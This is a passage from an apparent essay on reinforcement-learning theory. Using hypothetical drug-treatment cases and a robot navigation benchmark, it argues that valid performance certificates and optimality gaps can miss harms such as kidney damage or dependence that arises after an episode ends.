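As the program treats more patients, it becomes more certain that the strong drug has the higher return, and its certificates tighten. Eventually it reports that the strong drug's return is between 8.95 and 9.05 and that its gap is at most 0.1. Both statements are true. A valid certificate for the mild drug must be at least 1, because that drug gives one fewer symptom-free day on average. A hospital that intervenes whenever the certificate exceeds 0.5 would therefore stop the program from giving the mild drug and let it give the strong one. For every 10,000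 patients on the strong drug, 200 would have damaged kidneys.

Steier considers certificates especially attractive in safety-sensitive settings, where auditors want accountability for each decision. An auditor who checked this program's certificates against its records would find no errors.

On the robot navigation task where CPO stayed within budget on average, its return was 2.9. Three other algorithms had returns of about 25, but their average costs were 47 to 52, about twice the budget. A certificate for return alone would favour those three. Tetteh and Fleming could see the problem because the benchmark's designers had defined a cost. A separate cost limit would help the hospital in the same way, but only if someone recorded kidney damage.

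### Harm that outlasts the episode

The theory also assumes that each episode leaves the next one unaffected. Bongole and colleagues state explicitly that the model "is fixed across episodes". Suppose a ten-day program treats pain. A strong painkiller gives 9 pain-free days and a mild one gives 7, but one patient in 20 becomes dependent on the strong drug and loses 300 good days after leaving hospital. On average, patients on the strong drug gain 2 pain-free days during the episode and lose 15 good days afterwards.

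The certificate for the strong drug is valid and can become arbitrarily small. The patients who became dependent have left, so the data don't include what happens to them, and the transition probabilities within the episode never change. Even a perfect interval for the realised reward would not help, because the lost days fall outside the period it covers.

If those patients come back, the gap can leave out the harm in another way. Suppose a patient could have had 9 pain-free days on the first admission but, because of the dependence, can have at most 5 on the second. ORLC-SI would treat the dependence as part of the patient's context, so if the program achieves 5 days, its gap is zero. The optimality gap compares the policy with the best possible outcome for the patient as they now are, even when the program's earlier choice made their condition worse.

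The designer can bring later harm into the reward by making the episode longer, but this raises the lower bound on mistakes. For problems whose transition probabilities vary by step, the bound grows as H³, so following patients for a year instead of ten days raises it by a factor of about 49,000 for the same ε. With entropic risk at b = 0.1, the extra factor rises from 1.1 to about 5 trillion if every day can earn a reward of 1. The first results would also take a year to arrive, and by then a group of hospitals that starts 1,000 patients a day would have put 365,000 people on the program.
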